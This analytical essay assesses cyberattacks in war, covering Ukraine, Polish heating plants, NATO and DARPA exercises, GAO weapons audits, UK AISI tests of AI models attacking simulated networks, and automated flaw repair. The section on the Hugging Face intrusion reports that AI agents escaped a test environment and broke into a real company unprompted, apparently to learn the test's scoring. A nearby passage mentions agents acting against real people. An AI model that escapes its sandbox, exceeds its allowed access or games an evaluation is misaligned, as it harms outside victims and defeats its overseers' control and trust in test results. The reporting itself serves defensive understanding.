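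These arrangements made Ukraine dependent on a few foreign companies. The army came to rely heavily on Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. In 2022 Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to occupied Crimea for an attack with uncrewed boats. In July 2025 a software fault shut Starlink down worldwide for about two and a half hours, including along the front. Ukraine could not overrule the refusal or repair the fault. dev.ua reports that Kyivstar is working with Starlink on satellite service for mobile phones. This gives civilians another way to connect, but the army uses the same network, so a single failure could affect both.

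The dependence was still worth accepting, since the alternatives in 2022 were radios that Russia could jam and servers within range of Russian missiles. But Amazon and Microsoft gave Ukraine much of their help free, when Western governments and public opinion strongly supported the country. Another government can't count on that, so it should have contracts that still apply in wartime, a second supplier, and the means to run its most important registers at home if a provider withdraws.

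### Whether cyberattack matters much in war

Thomas Rid, a political scientist, argued in the article "Cyber War Will Not Take Place" (2012) and a later book that no cyberattack on record was an act of war. He used the Prussian strategist Carl von Clausewitz's definition, under which war is violent, is a means to an end, and has a political purpose. A cyberattack might have one or two of these features, but Rid found none with all three. He classed political cyberattacks as sabotage, espionage or subversion, which are much older than computers. He also thought cyberattacks could reduce violence, because a state that can disable a factory by computer has less need to bomb it.

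John Stone, a scholar of war, replied to Rid that an act of war need not kill anybody, since bombing an empty factory clearly counts. They disagree largely about whether destroying property is violent enough to count as war. Rid's argument about the word "war" is persuasive, but it is little help in estimating how much damage a defender should expect, because a country could suffer a ruinous attack that fell outside his definition.

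Lennart Maschmeyer's "The Subversive Trilemma" (2021) helps explain why cyberattacks on infrastructure have usually done little damage. He argues that attackers want fast, intense and controlled operations, but improving any one of these qualities tends to worsen the others. Attackers have to get into someone else's system and stay hidden, which takes time. If they hurry, they learn less about the system and are more likely to make mistakes. If they aim for a larger effect, they have to interfere with more of the system, which raises the risk of discovery or unintended consequences.

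The newer cases mostly fit:

| Attack | Earliest known activity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian grid, 2015 | 19 months before | Power cuts of up to six hours |
| Kyivstar, 2023 | At least 7 months before | No calls for two days, full service after eight |
| Large Polish heating plant, 2025 | Possibly 9 months before | Security software blocked the attack |
| Small Polish heating plant, 2025 | 11 days before | Brief shutdown, no loss of heat |

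At the small Polish plant, the attackers also failed to connect to some of the motor controls because they tried the wrong port, which CERT Polska blames on incomplete reconnaissance. Maschmeyer would expect such an error from attackers in a hurry. However, the table doesn't prove his theory, because defenders can tell when an intrusion began only if the logs survive, and long preparation didn't guarantee success.

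NotPetya is the best example of attackers losing control. In June 2017, Russian hackers hid this destructive program in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread to companies around the world, including some in Russia, and the White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion. None of the other attacks described here is known to have cost nearly as much. NotPetya fits Maschmeyer's account, but it also shows that attackers who don't mind where the damage falls can do a lot of it quickly. The Viasat attack was a smaller example of lost control, since disabling German wind farms was of no obvious use to Russian troops.

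Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov tested the effect on fighting directly in "Invisible Digital Front" (2019). They collected 1,841 cyberattacks and 26,289 physical military operations by the two sides in Ukraine between 2014 and 2016. Their statistical model predicts each day's events from those of the days before. In simplified form, if $x_t$ lists the cyber and physical attacks by each side on day $t$, then

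$$ x_t = A_1 x_{t-1} + \dots + A_p x_{t-p} + e_t, $$

where the matrices $A$ measure how strongly earlier events predict later ones and $e_t$ is whatever the model leaves unexplained. Physical attacks by one side were followed by more from the other. Cyberattacks had no detectable effect on the fighting, and the hackers did not seem to respond to the fighting either. Data from the war in Syria gave similar results.

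This is good evidence that routine hacking did not change the course of the fighting in those years, but weaker evidence about rare, large attacks. Most of the attacks were minor, such as flooding a website with traffic, and a daily count treats a blackout the same as an hour-long website outage. The study also can't detect the effect of stolen information that an army uses to choose a target weeks later, and its data end before the NotPetya, Viasat and Kyivstar attacks.

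The full invasion was a much harder test for cyberattacks, and they caused only limited disruption after years of predictions that it would be severe. Just Security discusses why. MIT Technology Review's *Russia hacked an American satellite company one hour before the Ukraine invasion* (2022) called the effectiveness of the opening attacks "an open question". Komarov's figures allow a rough comparison with physical attack. He told Mobile World Live that daily power cuts had at times put up to half of Kyivstar's network out of action. Those cuts were largely caused by Russian missile and drone strikes, which could be repeated the next day, whereas the hackers needed at least seven months inside the company to cause an outage that lasted a few days.

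The cyber operations of the 2026 war with Iran are hard to use as a further test because they took place alongside air strikes. If a radar stops working during a raid, the cause could be a hacker, a jammer, a severed cable or a bomb. Armies and hacker groups both tend to claim credit for such failures. A convincing case that a cyberattack was responsible would need the kind of evidence CERT Polska gathered in Poland, with a route of entry, surviving logs and a recovery time.

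The newer cases strengthen the view that cyberattacks rarely decide the outcome of fighting, but they also make the worst case look more serious. Kyivstar came close to a network outage lasting months and avoided it partly by luck. A state planning its defences should therefore worry less about the average attack than about a rare one that destroys equipment faster than anyone can replace it, or is timed to coincide with a missile strike.

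### Attacks that stayed hidden

The public record overrepresents attacks that people noticed. At the small Polish plant, maintenance was under way when the turbine stopped, so the company blamed a contractor's mistake and reported the event only for information. The Record reports that CERT Polska investigated because of the timing of the other attacks. In an ordinary week, the stoppage might well have been recorded as human error. Attackers also destroy evidence. At Kyivstar they wiped the servers that might have shown how they got in, and in Poland they wrecked the controller they had come through.

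Prevented attacks are even harder to count. Vitiuk said that the SSU thwarted more than 4,500 major cyberattacks in 2023. If ten others had succeeded, the defences would have failed about 0.2% of the time. But he did not define "major" or "thwarted", and an agency that wants a bigger budget has reason to define them broadly. The known cases could therefore be a tiny, unusually successful fraction of what Russia attempted, or a fairly large share of its serious attempts, which makes it hard to judge how much credit Ukraine's defences deserve.

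Vitiuk also said that about a year before the Kyivstar interview, Sandworm, a Russian military intelligence unit, had broken into another Ukrainian phone company, and that the SSU detected it because its own people were inside Russian systems. This is one of the few specific examples in favour of persistent engagement, but he did not name the company, and nobody outside can check his account. The same access evidently did not reveal the intruders in Kyivstar, who were there for at least seven months.

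## Exercises, audits and tests of automated attackers

Governments can also test their defences before a war. An exercise differs from a real attack, but its organisers know about every attempt, including the failures, whereas nobody knows about every attempted attack on Ukraine. In American and NATO exercises, participants have practised restarting a blacked-out grid and defending simulated national networks. British testers found in 2026 that AI models can carry out long network attacks without human help, which could leave defenders much less time to react.

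### Restarting a grid on Plum Island

In 2016 DARPA started RADICS (Rapid Attack Detection, Isolation and Characterization Systems), a programme that developed tools for restarting an electricity grid while attackers are still in its computers. According to Daily Energy Insider, the goal was to restore service within seven days of a major attack. The fourth and largest exercise ran from 1 to 7 November 2018 on Plum Island, a federal research site off Long Island where DARPA could isolate part of the island's grid.

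More than 100 people took part in the exercise, according to Defense One (2018). In the scenario, a cyberattack had left the country without power for weeks. CyberScoop reports that two mock utilities had to start from a generator, restore one substation at a time and synchronise their systems while under renewed attack. E&E News' *Grid planners put 'black start' technology to the test* describes how seven research projects tested their tools on live 13.2-kilovolt lines.

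At one point the attackers tripped the breakers in all seven low-voltage substations, and the crews had to begin again from nothing, Newman (2018) reports. Such setbacks quickly become expensive. If each of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p$, and any failure sends the crews back to the start, the average number of steps they need is

$$ \frac{p^{-n} - 1}{1-p}. $$

If every failure sends engineers back to the first substation, restarting seven substations takes about 11 steps on average when each step has a 10% chance of failure, and about 37 when the chance is 30%. Removing the intruder first may therefore save more time than working faster, although engineers would lose less progress at each setback if they restarted the grid as several separate islands.

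Walter Weiss, who managed the programme, told E&E News that he pushed the tools until he found their limits and then attacked harder. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but the changing difficulty makes timings hard to compare. DARPA apparently did not run the same restart with and without the tools, so the exercise can't show how much time they saved.

It did help expose bad assumptions. Tim Yardley, who led work on the testbed at the University of Illinois, said that some tools relied on conditions that a real restoration probably wouldn't provide (Information Trust Institute, *Illinois Principal Research Scientist examines power grid restoration*). DARPA's closing account of the programme (2021) describes a further exercise in October 2020.

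Plum Island's grid was easier to restart than a national one, partly because its lines were short and low-voltage. An unloaded power line behaves like a capacitor and draws charging power in proportion to the square of its voltage. Per kilometre, a 345-kilovolt line draws almost 700 times as much as a 13.2-kilovolt line with the same capacitance. In a national restart, this charging power can raise the voltage on a long line to dangerous levels before any customers are connected. The island's crews were also already on site and expecting trouble, whereas Ukrainian crews in 2015 had to travel to their substations.

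### Locked Shields

Locked Shields is an annual cyber defence exercise that tests people more than equipment. CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Tallinn, has organised it since 2010. The latest edition ended on 24 April 2026 and involved more than 4,000 people from 41 nations, according to SecurityWeek's *Locked Shields 2026* (2026). They formed 16 multinational teams, and each defended a set of national systems against a live red team. CCDCOE's *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026) says the organisers added an election system to targets that already included a power grid and air defence. The teams also had to handle legal questions, public communication and digital forensics.

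A joint team from Latvia and Singapore came first in Locked Shields 2026, according to *Latvia-Singapore team claim top spot at NATO's Locked Shields 2026* (2026) by LMT, a Latvian phone company that took part. Nordic Defence Sector (2026) reports that Sweden and France came third. Ukraine, which has far more experience of real attacks, formed a team with Romania and Moldova, according to Rozouvan's *Ukraine takes part in Locked Shields 2026 NATO cyber exercise* (2026).

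A ranking shows which team did best against this red team, but not whether any team did well enough, since one would have come first even if all 16 had lost their power grids. CCDCOE's *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace* (2025) says that scoring helps to measure and motivate performance, while the real aim is stronger cooperation. That approach is reasonable for training, but planners would find it more useful to know how long each service stayed up in the best, typical and worst teams. The organisers could publish these figures without naming any team.

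The systems are virtual, which makes them much easier to repair than real ones. A team can restore a virtual modem from a copy, but Viasat had to ship thousands of real ones. Nobody can jam a simulated radar or carry it away, either. The defenders also know which week the attack will come, and the red team has only days to work, whereas nobody expected the intruders at Kyivstar, who had months.

### The audit of American weapons

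The best public evidence on weapons dates from October 2018, when the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reviewed cyber tests that the Pentagon had run on major weapons in development. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) says the testers took control of systems relatively easily and operated largely undetected.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed weapon system tests dating from 2012 to 2017. One two-person team got into a system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. One programme had fixed only one of the 20 flaws found in an earlier test. GAO did not name the weapons, so outsiders can't tell which of these results apply to drones.

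Some programme officials told the auditors that their systems were secure and dismissed certain results as unrealistic. That objection is fair where the testers started with access that an outsider would first have to gain. However, the tests were short and excluded some parts of the weapons. A foreign state has years to prepare and can attack any part, so the tests probably missed serious flaws.

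A GAO follow-up in March 2021 found that the Pentagon had issued better guidance, given programmes more access to experts and tested its weapons more. But the auditors also examined contracts from five programmes, and three of the programmes had awarded theirs without any cybersecurity requirements. A manufacturer could therefore deliver an insecure weapon and still meet its contract, even though HACMS had shown by 2017 that engineers could build aircraft software to a much higher standard. The follow-up mainly examined procedures and contracts, so it can't show whether the weapons had become harder to break into.

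### AI models that attack networks

The testers in GAO's audit were skilled people, and an attacker can hire only so many of them. AI models may remove that limit. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well advanced models can carry out attacks using cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising them. One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, from first exploring a company's network to controlling all of it, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

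AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version finished in 6 of 10 attempts a month later. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

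Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement accurately. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would do at least this much better about 18% of the time by chance. But the newer version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had got stuck in that range's office network.

The Last Ones leaves out much of what protects a real company. AISI gave the model initial access to the network. There were no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for setting off alerts. If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each step, it would get through all 32 steps only $0.95^{32}$, or about 19%, of the time. The newer version's success rate would then fall from 60% to about 12%. Those odds would be too low for an attacker who needed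 to break into one particular power company, though an attacker with many targets might accept them.

AISI then built harder ranges. On 1 December 2026 it published results for Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has strong security controls and no deliberately planted route in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

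Each model started on a networked computer without login details and had to obtain the stored form of an administrator's password for the research department's systems. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The range had taken five months to design, build and secure, and AISI said the models solved it the first time it was used (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026).

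This result is much stronger than the one in April, but conditions still favoured the attacker. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection on its computers but no security team, and one important Windows defence was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

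AISI calls the findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models could achieve more with better tools, a bigger budget or human help. That fairly describes what they can do from inside such a network. It is less convincing for an attack from outside, because the router mistake made one unnecessary. AISI plans to test attacks from both inside and outside in the next version.

AISI also estimates how quickly the models are improving. In February 2026 it found that the length of cyber task a model could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, roughly a sixfold increase per year. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. However, only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, so the tests can barely measure the strongest models.

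### How fast the defender has to be

A defender who takes time $t_d$ to detect an intruder and $t_c$ to contain him will stop an attack that needs time $t_a$ only if

$$ t_d + t_c < t_a. $$

At GPT-6.2 Astra's median speed, an attack that began at 6 p.m. on a Friday would finish at about 9:30 the next morning. Its fastest run took just over five hours, which would put the finish at about 11 p.m. the same night. A company whose security staff work office hours would find out on Monday. Real networks are usually bigger and messier than Zero Energy, which would slow the attacker down, but many are also less secure.

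After the December results, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to fix flaws within hours instead of days, and to prepare to isolate infected systems while keeping critical services running. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes him as saying the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

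If people are too slow, software will have to make some of these decisions. An attacker could exploit this by faking an intrusion, just as they could fake tampering to make a drone disable itself. Automatic responses should therefore be small and easy to reverse. Cutting off one office computer for an hour is usually harmless, but a person should decide whether to disconnect a substation.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

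In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking ability when they escaped the test environment and, without being told to, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) says the attack relied on newly discovered flaws and reached a live network. Booz Allen sells cyber services and has a reason to stress the danger, but other accounts support the main facts. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring worked.

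The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers only on 20 July, according to its incident report, so for a week after the attack ended it apparently did not know what they had done. This was not a takeover, because no adversary was directing the agents, and an owner who watches only for hostile commands would miss this kind of failure.

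The case is strong evidence that AI agents can break into a working company, which no test on a cyber range can show. It is little evidence of how often they would succeed, because it is a single incident involving hundreds of agents. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes another incident, in the institute's own testing, in which agents took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened their internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work around the start of October. The Zero Energy tests ran with no internet connection.

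### Finding and repairing flaws automatically

The same abilities can help defenders. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge ended in August 2025 with a contest in which seven automated systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. They searched real open-source programs for 63 flaws that the organisers had planted. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of these flaws and repaired 43, taking 45 minutes on average to submit a repair. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted.

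The teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and repaired 43. That is 68% of all the planted flaws and about 80% of those found, though DARPA gives 68% as the share of identified flaws that were repaired. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems found 37% and repaired 25%. Changes in the rules and test programs may account for part of the improvement, but it is too large for them to be the most likely explanation.

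The widely quoted cost of $152 per task is also easy to misread. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that it counts every successful submission as a task, including a demonstration that a flaw exists or a correct assessment of a bug report. The teams spent $359,000 in all on computing and AI models, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they repaired. This figure overstates the cost of a repair by one good system, since seven competitors were often working on the same flaw, but it leaves out two years of development.

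Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) are less flattering in *SoK*, although several of them had competed in the final or helped to run it. They found that fuzzing, a standard technique that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until it crashes, could detect 34 of the 63 flaws under ideal conditions. The competing systems found 22 that fuzzing missed, mostly because their AI models could infer what input the program required. But two of the top three systems stopped running well before the end, so reliability had a large effect on the ranking.

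Bad repairs are more worrying than missed flaws. Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler AI tools the planted flaws to fix, then had people check the repairs that passed every automatic test. Between 38% and 46% of those repairs were wrong. Some stopped the crash without removing its cause. One repair to an image program produced incorrect colours along the edges. A person might not notice this, but it could confuse a drone that navigates by camera. The winning system did better, with about 84% of its repairs correct, but two other systems each got less than a third right.

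The teams kept working after the final. By March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and earned $830,000 in prizes, Cybersecurity Dive reports. One team found flaws in U-Boot, which starts many embedded devices. Flaws in U-Boot can undermine secure boot. Infrastructure operators have been slower to use the new tools. Theori, which came third in the final, had signed up fewer than five operators.

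AI companies have also tried to give defenders a head start. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and set up Project Glasswing, which ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* describes as a cybersecurity testing alliance with other AI laboratories and companies. Early access lets defenders find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them, but the advantage lasts only until attackers get a similar model. Defenders also need early access to each new generation, because a stronger model is likely to find flaws that the last one missed.

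### Machines that miss the repair

A repair protects machines already in use only after the manufacturer adds the new code to its own software, tests it and signs an update, and the owner installs it. Suppose automated tools repair 68% of flaws, as in the final, manufacturers pass on 80% of the repairs, and owners install each of those on half of all machines. A typical machine would then be protected against only about 27% of the flaws. Making the AI better at finding flaws would not improve the two weakest steps.

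Publishing a repair can even make an unrepaired machine less safe, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program and work out the flaw. If this takes him 20 days and the owner installs the update after 30, the machine is at risk for 10 days. If an AI model cuts the attacker's time to one day, the machine is at risk for 29 days. To get back to 10, the owner would have to install the update within 11 days. A machine that never receives the update stays at risk for as long as it is in use.

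Manufacturers could keep flaws secret to protect machines that can't be updated, but attackers with strong models may find the flaws anyway, and secrecy would leave every other machine without a repair. Publishing is probably still the better policy, though it puts the owners of machines that can't be updated at more risk so that everyone else can be safer.

An update may not arrive for many reasons. The faulty code may be in memory that nobody can rewrite, or the manufacturer may have closed. Infrastructure operators often run customised equipment and struggle to test a repair without stopping the service. For a drone in the field, the radio link can be the obstacle. A 10-megabyte update would take more than two hours over a jam-resistant link of 10 kilobits a second, and an enemy could jam even that. Bringing the drone back to base is usually faster, but a ground sensor or a buoy may be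 out of reach for months.

Automated tools also have more trouble with the software in such machines. Manufacturers often supply it only as binary code, the instructions that the processor runs, which is harder for AI models to analyse than the source code that programmers write. For this reason, Trail of Bits, the runner-up in DARPA's contest, had to build a new system to examine medical devices. The contest's final also included FreeRTOS, a small operating system for embedded devices, and lwIP, which handles their network connections, but neither counted towards the score because the organisers had not supplied the test programs the contest required.

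An owner can sometimes protect an old machine by placing a newer device in front of it. For example, a replaceable radio module could discard malformed messages before they reached a flight controller that can't handle them safely. This works only if the attack has to pass through that module, so a flaw in how the drone's camera software handles images would remain exposed. Haigh advises taking systems offline if nobody can scan, patch or monitor them properly. For a drone, that means grounding it or flying it without a control link.
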